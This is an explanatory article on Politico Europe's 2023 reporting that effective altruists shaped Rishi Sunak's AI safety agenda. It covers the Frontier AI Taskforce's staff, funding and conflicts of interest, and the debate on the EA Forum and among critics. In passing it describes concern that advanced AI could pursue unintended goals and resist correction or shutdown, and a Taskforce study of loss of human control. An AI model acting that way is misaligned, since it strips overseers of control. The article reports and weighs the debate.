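# Politico Europe's 2023 reporting on effective altruism and UK AI policy

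## What Politico Europe reported, and when

On 14 September 2023 Politico Europe, the European edition of the American political news outlet, published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, was to host an international summit on AI safety about seven weeks later. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or take control from it. Clarke linked people with this view, particularly the effective altruism movement, to the British government's turn that year towards the most extreme risks from AI. This summary is based on other publications' descriptions of the article, not on the article itself.

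The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, cites Clarke to support its complaint that in 2023 worries about human extinction often eclipsed the harms already arising from corporate control of AI and drew attention away from enforcing existing law. The link in the institute's footnote contains the words "pivot", "safety summit" and "effective altruism", which summarise the story. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the journalism non-profit The Citizens, came out on 30 October. It refers readers to the Politico story for further concerns about the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under human control, and about the effect of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda. These citations show what the article was about, but they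 don't test its evidence, because both organisations already thought that existential risk was getting too much attention.

Showing that a group is shaping policy requires evidence that the policy changed and that the group helped change it, not just that its members were present when it was made. The government's own publications make it easy to check that British policy changed between March and September 2023, but it is much harder to establish why.

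### Effective altruism and the case for working on AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (Tiratelli, 2023), an article for the left-wing British site Novara Media, dates the movement to the early 2010s. Its followers gave a large part of their income, 10% for most, to global health programmes or as cash to people in developing countries. (Tiratelli, a sociologist at University College London, has done the same since 2014.) Byline Times described the movement as centred on "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Earning to give is one of several practices in EA, and someone who joined to buy malaria nets may have no interest in AI.

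Effective altruism's interest in AI comes from longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. If future people count as much as people alive now, and there could be a trillion of them, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, which few charities can match. Existential risks also include nuclear war and pandemics, but AI gets special attention because a system that outperformed people at most tasks, and pursued something its makers did not intend, might be impossible to correct or switch off. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom examined such dangers in detail in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

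The calculation depends on its inputs, and nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, or how far a given grant lowers it, with nearly the precision the argument seems to offer. Tiratelli's jibe about an effective altruist's run for Congress in Oregon, "gut feelings dressed up as mathematics", also applies here. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a non-profit that scrutinises the social effects of automated systems, accepts that long-term risks matter and that evidence should guide good works. It objects that both schools of thought have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects, and that they receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

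A person can fear AI without being an effective altruist. Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. A 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, counts the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the "AI safety people", then describes a technology elite, some of it inspired by EA and longtermism, that amplifies the warnings. This overlap complicates Clarke's subject, because a minister who heard about extinction from Hinton might repeat the same sentence as one who heard about it from an EA-funded think tank.

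AI did not dominate EA's spending either. The largest funder associated with the movement, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By Tiratelli's figures of April 2023, it had directed nearly half of its $2.3bn in grants to global health and development. Some $280m, or 12%, went to what Tiratelli calls "AI ethics", which probably means the fund's work on risks from advanced AI. That was still a large sum for a field as small as AI safety was.

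### British policy from March to September 2023

In early 2023, Sunak's government wanted its AI policy to promote growth. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) presented to Parliament on 29 March, proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that a chatbot used to summarise a long article presents very different risks from the same chatbot used to give medical advice. Existing regulators were to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. There would be no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation, so the principles would initially have no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles later, unless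 the voluntary approach worked.

The white paper stated that specific regulatory action on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "would be premature". It also conceded that such models needed "careful attention", which left ministers room to change course. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) quote both passages in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ministers also announced £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its stated purpose at that point was to secure "sovereign capabilities" and the broad adoption of safe and reliable models, which made safety one aim of an industrial project.

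Pressure to go further came from several directions, and much of it had no obvious link to EA. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Around the time of the white paper, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter in the Commons and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plan as "toothless exhortation". He objected that it failed to regulate AI development in areas where no regulator existed, an objection that does not depend on concern about extinction.

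On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The same text still defended the white paper as a deliberately agile response. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In the New Statesman article *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) counted more than 350 scientists and industry leaders among the signatories. Hinton signed, as did the heads of the three companies Sunak had met.

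Downing Street and three company heads had jointly put their names to the phrase "existential threats" before the extinction statement came out, which counts against any simple account in which that statement changed the government's mind. Ritchie and colleagues add that the three argued to Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI, an idea that a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018. The companies therefore look at least as close to the decision as any charity or think tank. This need not contradict Clarke's headline, since "Silicon Valley doomers" could include a chief executive who signs a warning about extinction, but the phrase is loose enough that it's important to specify who is meant.

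At the end of May, the government's policy on AI still did not fully match its language. Hayward wrote the day after the extinction statement that the government was "keenly light touch" and that Britain risked being squeezed between the United States and the EU, which was finishing a broad AI law.

The government's emphasis changed in June. It promised a summit where countries, companies and researchers would agree safety measures for "the most significant risks from AI" in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release issued the day Sunak met President Biden at the White House. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) told an audience of technology companies that AI's own pioneers were warning of dangers, including the most extreme, and that leading on AI therefore "also means leading on AI safety". The three companies had agreed to give early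 or priority access to their models for safety research. Sunak also said Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government", referring to the Taskforce's £100m, which ministers had first presented as money for national capability and adoption.

Much of the speech remained a pitch for investment, with passages on tax, visas, stock market listings and the number of British start-ups worth over a billion dollars. Sunak announced no new law. What had changed was the risk he chose to talk about and the job he gave the Taskforce, which over the summer got a new chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, and then a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.)

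Others noticed the shift well before Clarke wrote about it. Sanchez Graells, a legal scholar, observed that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action and that a prime minister with a pro-technology reputation appeared to be "quickly shifting position". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that Tiratelli links to EA, discussed the same months in its response to the government's consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). The think tank said it was pleased with the March white paper, and particularly with the recognition that foundation models might need different treatment, which suggests it was not lobbying to overturn the paper. It also noted that a lot had happened since, including heightened concern about "societal-scale risks".

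### Earlier reports on the same network

Ten months earlier, in November 2022, Politico Europe had reported on the Future of Life Institute's lobbying in Brussels over the AI Act, then a draft EU law. According to a summary by NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, the institute had a team of three in the city, where it had opened an office in mid-2021. Its backers included Elon Musk, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. Among other things, it wanted a wider ban on AI that manipulates people, because the European Commission's proposal covered only "subliminal" methods. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament steering the bill, was by then pushing to extend the ban. Kai Zenner, an adviser to another member working on the law, found the lobbyists pragmatic and technically competent, if "sometimes a bit too worried about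 technology".

In that report, Politico had already noted the institute's ties to effective altruism and the fear that unlikely dangers would distract from pressing ones, so its framing in September 2023 was not new. It had also reported that Google and Microsoft lost arguments to the institute in Brussels. This is hard to reconcile with a charge that Byline Times and others made in 2023, that talk of doom serves big technology companies by shifting attention from their present conduct and keeping competitors out. But both may be right about different episodes, since a group can fight Google over one clause of a European law while the head of Google's AI laboratory warns a British prime minister about existential threats.

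The closer precursor was Tiratelli's article of 7 April 2023 on EA funding in British politics. It reported that the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of parliamentarians led by the Labour MP Bambos Charalambous, had received £242,000 from prominent EA enthusiasts, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, making it one of the twenty richest groups of its kind. Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, had received £30,000 for a policy adviser from a new organisation called Labour for the Long Term. The organisation told Tiratelli that it did not campaign for or align itself with longtermism or effective altruism. It would not name its donors but said they were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity.

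Tiratelli also quoted an anonymous source in the Cabinet Office, the UK government's central department, who said that EA-affiliated research centres had built a "revolving door" between themselves and the civil service. One example was Impactful Government Careers, a mentoring service organised by a civil servant on a career break, with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, set up by two former civil servants, which received over £2m a year, a substantial part of it from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris. For comparison, Tiratelli noted that the Institute for Public Policy Research, a long-established left-wing think tank, had raised £2.7m in 2021.

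Novara Media corrected the article on 20 April. The errors concerned Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor whose exchange, FTX, had collapsed the previous November. An earlier version said that several EA leaders had known of his fraud for years, when Time magazine had reported only that they had received warnings of unethical, duplicitous and negligent behaviour. It also reported that Bankman-Fried had said EA itself was a cover for fraud, when he had admitted that "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". The correction did not concern the British figures.

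Tiratelli's article appeared nine days after the white paper and goes into detail on money and careers, but it contains nothing about the government's AI policy. Its main example of EA's influence on domestic policy is housing, where Labour for the Long Term backed "street votes", a scheme to let residents of a street decide on local development. Both politicians whose funding it itemises belonged to Labour, then in opposition. Clarke took up the subject five months later to explain a change in what a Conservative prime minister was doing.

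## What official records show about the people involved

The Taskforce is the obvious place to look for any effective altruists who shaped Sunak's AI policy from inside government, because ministers used it to bring in outside experts. Its press releases, its progress reports and its leaders' answers to parliamentary committees show who worked with it and where they came from. They contain less about money, and very little about anyone's beliefs on subjects other than AI.

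### The Taskforce and its £100m

Ministers announced the Taskforce in March 2023 and set its starting budget on 24 April in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The money was for foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, and ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. Donelan said that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in making these systems safe and reliable, but her reason was that businesses and the public would then trust them enough to adopt them.

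When the UK government announced the Taskforce's chair on 18 June, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research had moved to the top of the job description. The Taskforce would have the same "delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so its chair could make decisions quickly. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself "a start-up inside government" but said it followed the same rules as everyone else. It was part of DSIT, the technology department, and the department's most senior civil servant, the permanent secretary, was responsible for the spending. Treasury controls applied, and ministers answered to Parliament.

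Five days later, Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, transcribed in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Baroness Harding asked how he meant to spend the £100m. He replied that he would spend it mainly on recruiting AI researchers. He said he had ten so far with real frontier expertise, and that private firms were offering such people ten times the pay. Harding observed that £100m "does buy you quite a lot of them". A ministerial answer from about the same time, republished by the website Parallel Parliament, gave the number as 14. In November, Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, told a Commons committee that the £100m covered that financial year and the next, and that the government would maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade.

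Ministers had announced money in April for infrastructure and procurement, but by the autumn it was going mostly to a small research team. That is stronger evidence of a change in policy than anything in Sunak's speeches. Hogarth denied that the Taskforce had given up on AI's opportunities and called it "a sequencing challenge", with the national security risks coming first.

### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth founded the concert-listings start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. Since 2018 he had co-written the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. He chaired the Taskforce unpaid, alongside his regular job.

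He clearly thought that AI was dangerous and that governments had neglected the problem. In the June press release he described AI safety as "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He told the Lords committee that the computing power available to a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years, while investment in companies trying to build "super-intelligent AI" had risen from $20m to $20bn. When asked whether the technology was overhyped or underhyped, he said underhyped. As examples of the danger, he cited cyberattacks, biological attacks and the WannaCry ransomware, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts. Someone could reach these views by reading about existential risk or by investing in AI companies for several years.

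Explaining how he set priorities, Hogarth said that "people inside the frontier community" had started to point at risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that the Taskforce was trying to get ahead of them. The chair thus publicly acknowledged that AI insiders had helped decide what the government looked at first. But the frontier community includes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as people at EA-funded charities, and Hogarth did not say which he meant. Harding pointed out that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and cited Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP, as someone with a different point of view.

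In its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords committee was more concerned about Hogarth's investments than his opinions. It noted that he and his investment platform had put money into businesses "directly associated with the policy area he would be leading". The report's references include a database entry for Conjecture, a London start-up working on AI safety. When the government announced his appointment, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models "or foundation model safety tools". Including safety tools was sensible because the owner of a company that tests AI models stands to gain if the government requires testing. A financial interest can therefore lead a chair to exaggerate the risks of AI as easily as to play them down.

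Hogarth told the committee that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, and that there was "some definite lunacy" in selling valuable shares to do an unpaid job. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, then asked the department for details. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" measures for each of his direct and indirect holdings. The June press release had promised that these would take effect from the start of his role, but four months later she was still describing them as in progress.

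The committee found "no suggestion of a link" between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it objected that the government had set no deadline for confirming that the measures were complete, and recommended a public statement within six months of any such appointment. It cited Clarke's article as evidence of the public interest in Hogarth and "his position on AI policy". Its finding covers his investments and leaves open whether his opinions or contacts had any effect.

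In a later declaration of interests, published by the UK government, Hogarth is still listed as a partner at Plural and chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company, with several other directorships. He declared no voluntary roles, a category that would probably include a post at a charity. The declaration does not require anyone to disclose their philosophical views.

### Matt Clifford

According to the April press release, Clifford would advise Sunak and Donelan on the Taskforce's development while they looked for a chair. He was already chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money, and he ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people build technology start-ups. By September he was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, alongside Jonathan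 Black, a civil servant on leave at Oxford. He was therefore involved in the Taskforce's design, its outside advice and the event where it would present its first results. The Taskforce considered this good coordination, but it also meant that any blind spot he had might affect all three.

Hogarth became chair on 18 June, after Sunak had announced the summit and given his London Tech Week speech, so the chairmanship can't explain either. Clifford had been advising ministers since at least April, so he is much more likely than Hogarth to have influenced the change. But the official papers establish only that he had access, not what he advised or whether Sunak took the advice.

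The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a Commons hearing on 8 November, records his views two days before he left the role. He attributed the summit's focus to the size of the next investments in AI. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60m on training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. He said nobody could predict what those models would be able to do. He worried about hostile people obtaining such systems, and about "more catastrophic risks" as society handed over more of its processes to AI. He also told the MPs that "this is not a doom and gloom story", counted bias as a safety risk and rejected the division of risks into long-term and short-term.

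Clifford said people had often asked him why an entrepreneur and investor would stress safety over innovation. He answered that people will adopt AI only if it is safe. Donelan had made the same commercial argument in April, and it does not depend on any view about whether AI could cause human extinction.

He also rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms end up steering their regulator. He said the summit's approach was that anyone building something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny", while small businesses using the finished models would be left alone. This answers the complaint that safety rules would crush small competitors. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the large companies were too close to the government, since, as Clifford told the same hearing, their promises to let the government test their models were not binding.

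When an MP asked Clifford why he wasn't staying on, he replied that he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". He later took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called "a clear conflict of interest". After he resigned from ARIA, the committee asked whether the government's rules could catch such conflicts before an appointment. The Anthropic job came after his work for Sunak, so it isn't evidence that he had a conflict in 2023.

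### Advisers, researchers and partners

The Frontier AI Taskforce named its advisers and first researchers in its September report. It added two more people in a second report on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

| Person | Role | Home institution or previous post |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | University of Montreal; Mila, an AI institute |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Alignment Research Center; formerly OpenAI |
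| Matt Collins | Advisory board | Deputy national security adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Advisory board | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Advisory board | Chief scientific adviser for national security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Advisory board | Academy of Medical Royal Colleges |
| Matt Clifford | Advisory board vice-chair | ARIA; Entrepreneur First |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Prime minister's private office |
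| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Planning research before the summit | University of Cambridge |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Researcher at DSIT | PhD, on pause |
| Jade Leung | Research team | OpenAI |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Safety infrastructure and social effects | Humane Intelligence |
| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Secondees | Collective Intelligence Project |

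Three of the seven board members worked in national security. The AI safety field was much more prominent among the researchers. In September the Taskforce reported that its team included people with experience at Microsoft, DeepMind and three AI safety groups: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement in May.

By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four of them work mainly on the safety of advanced AI: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research and ARC Evals, which tests models for catastrophic risks. Trail of Bits covered cybersecurity and Gryphon Scientific covered biosecurity. The others were the research institute RAND, the AI companies Advai and Faculty, the Collective Intelligence Project, and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for giving researchers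 access to AI systems. Faculty, like the charities, had welcomed the policy it was now helping to carry out. Its chief executive had praised the Taskforce in the government's April press release.

The partners seem to have had some effect on the Taskforce's work. The Taskforce had been working with Apollo to study the possible loss of human control over AI, one of four subjects it planned to demonstrate at the summit. The others were misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress. But the Taskforce announced its first partnerships three months after Sunak's June speech, so this influence was on how the government carried out its new policy rather than on the decision to adopt it.

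Rajkumar, like Clifford, was there early enough to have influenced that decision. Donelan recruited him, and he joined DSIT in April. When Hogarth arrived in June, Rajkumar was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety, which is the most direct statement of personal influence in either progress report. Neither report connects Rajkumar, a PhD student, with EA.

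Hogarth also described a looser network. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, he learned that AI researchers had been urging their contacts to join the Taskforce and "spending their goodwill with company leaders" on its behalf, without his knowledge. He thanked them in the October report as an "emerging international network of people who take this technology seriously". He did not name them, but some may well have been effective altruists.

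In July, while this network was growing, the government disbanded the AI Council, an expert advisory body it had set up in 2019. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member, told the Lords committee that the council had been concerned about the power that software engineers and their employers hold over governments. In a minister's written answer of 26 October, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, Scully (2023) explained that the members' terms had ended and that DSIT would set up a wider group of advisers. Whatever the reason for the change, it probably shifted advice towards security and frontier risks.

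The Taskforce described only Siddarth and Huang as on secondment, and their task was to help develop tests of AI's social effects. Either the lender or the host can pay a secondee's salary, and neither progress report specifies who paid theirs. The reports also don't list the partners' funders, so they don't show which partners, if any, had EA-linked money. That will remain unknown until someone checks the grant records of Open Philanthropy and similar funders.

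### Sorting the links

"Linked to effective altruism" could mean that a person belongs to the movement, takes its money, used to work for one of its organisations, agrees with some of its conclusions, or has merely met people who do. Paul Christiano, who was closer to the AI safety field than almost anyone else on the advisory board, is a good test case for these different meanings.

The Taskforce's reports contain no record of Christiano or anyone else calling themselves an effective altruist, or holding a post in an organisation that exists to promote the movement. Declared membership of this kind would be the best evidence of belief.

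A funding link requires a payment from a donor to a recipient, and the reports record no such payment involving Christiano. Tiratelli did document funding links between the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and its donors.

Paul Christiano's employment is easy to establish. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, an organisation about which Byline Times referred its readers to Clarke. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she worked on the governance of very advanced AI. These jobs are good evidence of expertise and contacts. They also connect both people to a company whose models the Taskforce meant to test, which might be a concern regardless of any link to effective altruism.

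It is safe to infer some shared views from Christiano's career. He set up a centre for keeping advanced AI under control, so he presumably thinks it might get out of control. But Bengio shares that concern, and longtermism includes further claims about the value of future people that an engineer need not accept to work on the problem.

Acquaintance is the weakest evidence that two people share an affiliation. Christiano sat on a board with Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, but that does not suggest that she was an effective altruist.

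If a search of grant records found EA money at the Alignment Research Center, it would show that a funder liked the centre's work. It would not show what the staff believed, because people take jobs for the research, the colleagues or the salary, and some will have joined before the grant. Even a person's own habits can be misleading evidence of their beliefs. Tiratelli gives to charity on the same scale as many effective altruists, but wrote one of the more hostile profiles of the movement.

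The grant could still matter, because a conflict of interest doesn't depend on whether someone believes in effective altruism. DSIT's rules cover any "actual, potential or perceived" interest that might conflict with a public duty. ARC Evals was a Taskforce partner, and Christiano had co-founded the centre it came from. If the government decided that every frontier model needed the kind of test ARC Evals ran, demand for its work would grow, and its donors might well give more. Christiano would then have been advising the government on a matter that affected his own organisation. The usual remedy is to declare the interest and stay out of the relevant decisions. The Taskforce promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy, but didn't explain in its progress reports how it applied that policy to the advisory board.

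Conflict-of-interest rules do little about a group of people who sincerely agree with each other, because selling shares doesn't change their views. The House of Lords committee separately recommended that DSIT guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" by building outside criticism into its policy work, along with red teaming, in which people are assigned to argue against a proposal. The committee had also asked the minister what the department was doing about the problem, and he did not suggest that stronger safeguards were coming.

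## How readers and critics responded

Few published responses deal with Clarke's article itself. The AI Now Institute, Byline Times and the House of Lords committee cited it in passing, and some effective altruists argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion website. Many others didn't mention the article but attacked the policy it described. Their criticism is relevant to judging the policy, but it can't confirm Clarke's account of where the policy came from.

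### The discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum

James Herbert, who worked for the Dutch organisation EA Netherlands, discussed the article in a short post. He thought it had "an underlying narrative of a covert group exercising undue influence over the government". He attributed this partly to the movement's reliance on the "inside game" of seeking change through officials and experts, rather than the "outside game" of public campaigning. Herbert accepted that the inside game was cost-effective in the short term, but he worried that such articles would make influential people avoid any association with EA and so undermine the policies it wanted. Apart from the effects of press coverage, he also doubted that it was right to guide society "without broader societal participation".

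A commenter called Daniel_Eth replied that the coverage was mostly a result of success, and that if Sunak had called for AI to progress as fast as possible, journalists would have written about Silicon Valley accelerationists shaping his plans. Daniel_Eth also argued that public campaigning wouldn't help much, because opponents call a lone advocate a would-be tyrant, a small group a conspiracy and a large group an uninformed mob. Herbert couldn't recall many reputable publications describing Black Lives Matter or Extinction Rebellion that way. Daniel_Eth answered that Fox News and other conservative outlets did.

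Daniel_Eth is probably right that any group with influence over AI policy would have attracted hostile coverage, but seeking influence through insiders does affect what kind. It is hard to accuse a mass campaign of working in secret, and its size is at least some evidence that people outside the movement's own organizations support its demands.

Other commenters were less troubled. Chris Leong took the article as a sign that the inside game had been "incredibly successful", and wanted it to stay the priority, with some books and podcasts to build public support. Leong's evidence for this success was the article itself, so the comment doesn't corroborate the article. Another commenter thought Britain's new interest in existential risk was "well worth a few negative articles". Someone replied that Politico was perhaps the most influential news source for decision-makers in the EU.

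One commenter urged effective altruists working on AI to help researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as bias and the concentration of power, because most of the criticism came from that field. The commenter also saw a danger in a movement "so deeply connected to one foundation", and expected Open Philanthropy to become a political target, as the financier George Soros had. In reply, some people cited papers that safety and ethics researchers had already written together. Others thought a few prominent critics were too hostile for cooperation to change what they told journalists, though David Mathers added that this was no reason to turn down good joint projects.

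Herbert also described an event in Brussels whose host had asked him to hide his employer, fearing that opponents would use the connection to discredit the hosts. He said many effective altruists he knew in policy jobs felt they should keep their involvement secret. Another commenter strongly advised against hiding anything. Herbert's account of other people is secondhand, and it concerns Brussels rather than London. Still, if people in policy avoid the label, as he suggests, the lack of declared effective altruists in the Taskforce's papers is weaker evidence of their absence.

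The thread shows what some members thought. It is not evidence of what effective altruists in general believed, let alone the public, because people who join an argument about their movement's reputation may not be typical members.

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported from Washington on AI policy fellows with ties to Open Philanthropy. The forum member who posted the story read it as suggesting that the fellows might be sympathetic to the big AI companies or preoccupied with distant risks. Some readers accused Politico of bad faith and of requiring less proof for criticism than for defence. Another reader thought it "very reasonable" to raise conflicts of interest over Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family ties to the industry.

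### Whether effective altruists want superintelligence "at all costs"

The forum's main complaint about accuracy concerned one sentence. One commenter quoted Clarke's article as saying that effective altruists broadly believe "super-intelligent AI should be pursued at all costs", and said they stopped reading there. Herbert called the claim "incredibly inaccurate". Another member said that most effective altruists would find the idea abhorrent and contrary to their basic goals. The claim also seems inconsistent with the article's headline, which refers to "doomers".

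A commenter called Sean_o_h had heard versions of the claim several times, including from people who should have known better. He proposed a survey to separate four opinions that are easy to confuse: that superintelligence is worth any cost, that its benefits outweigh its risks, that they do so only if the chance of doom is below some level, and that it is undesirable even if it can be made safe. David Moss, who works on the regular survey of the movement, offered to consider it. Herbert thought the claim was so wrong that a survey was unnecessary. Another commenter doubted that a survey would persuade critics who could see how close the movement was to people building AI.

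Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey of about 1,850 members' priorities. Around 70% rated the risks of AI as a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global health and poverty. Members who prioritise AI risk presumably don't want AI developed regardless of the danger, but they might still want the technology.

The first poll in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, which a forum member ran in August 2025, asked people to place themselves on a scale from subsidising AI everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most tasks. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5%, or about two people, wanted to speed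 AI up, and only in a safer American laboratory. The forum member warned that so small a sample could be badly biased, but the bias would have to be enormous to hide broad support for superintelligence at all costs.

A larger survey had similar results for people who work on AI safety. AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covered about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, but they generally rejected the idea that safety research should stop if it might also make AI more capable.

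That combination may explain why people keep repeating the claim. In a second forum poll, with 27 votes, at least two-thirds thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making the models more powerful. A commenter on another forum post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, argued that most of the movement's money and influence supported a race to superintelligence, conducted "safely". A critic who judges effective altruists by where some of them work could reasonably see them as helping to build the technology they fear. But the available surveys contradict the disputed sentence, which is about what effective altruists believe.

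### Distraction from present harms

By the time of the summit in November 2023, people across British politics were complaining that Sunak was neglecting AI's present harms. The week before the summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, noted that critics thought the guest list too narrow and the agenda too gloomy and speculative. On the right, Kuszynski (2023) accepted in *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the website ConservativeHome, that chatbots might help someone plan a biological attack, but argued that regulation should concentrate on jobs and inequality. The article cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk in Europe and the United States.

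Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, took a similar view to the AI Now Institute. In a speech in London during the summit, she called the existential threats profound, then said that harms already under way "also feel existential" to many people. Her examples were people hurt by faulty or discriminatory AI systems.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) develop the objection most fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, AlgorithmWatch's position paper. They accept that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory inform each other, but argue that in the longtermist calculation no present harm can outweigh even a tiny chance of extinction. They also think the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, weak democracies could fail to cooperate, and the world could then be unable to deal with an existential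 threat. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as an AI that escapes control, yet longtermists pay it much less attention.

This is a good objection to a person or fund that sets priorities by that calculation, but it applies less clearly to the movement as a whole. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, and only a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the main focus. Respondents to the 2024 survey that Ballan describes would have split resources almost evenly between longtermist causes and causes that help people today. There is also no sign that Sunak's ministers weighed trillions of future lives against present ones.

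Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into steps and found the links between them weak. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2bn, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the alarm. They add that even if the talk did attract investment, some of that money could go towards fixing present problems. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

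In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news about AI affects ordinary people's views of its risks. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

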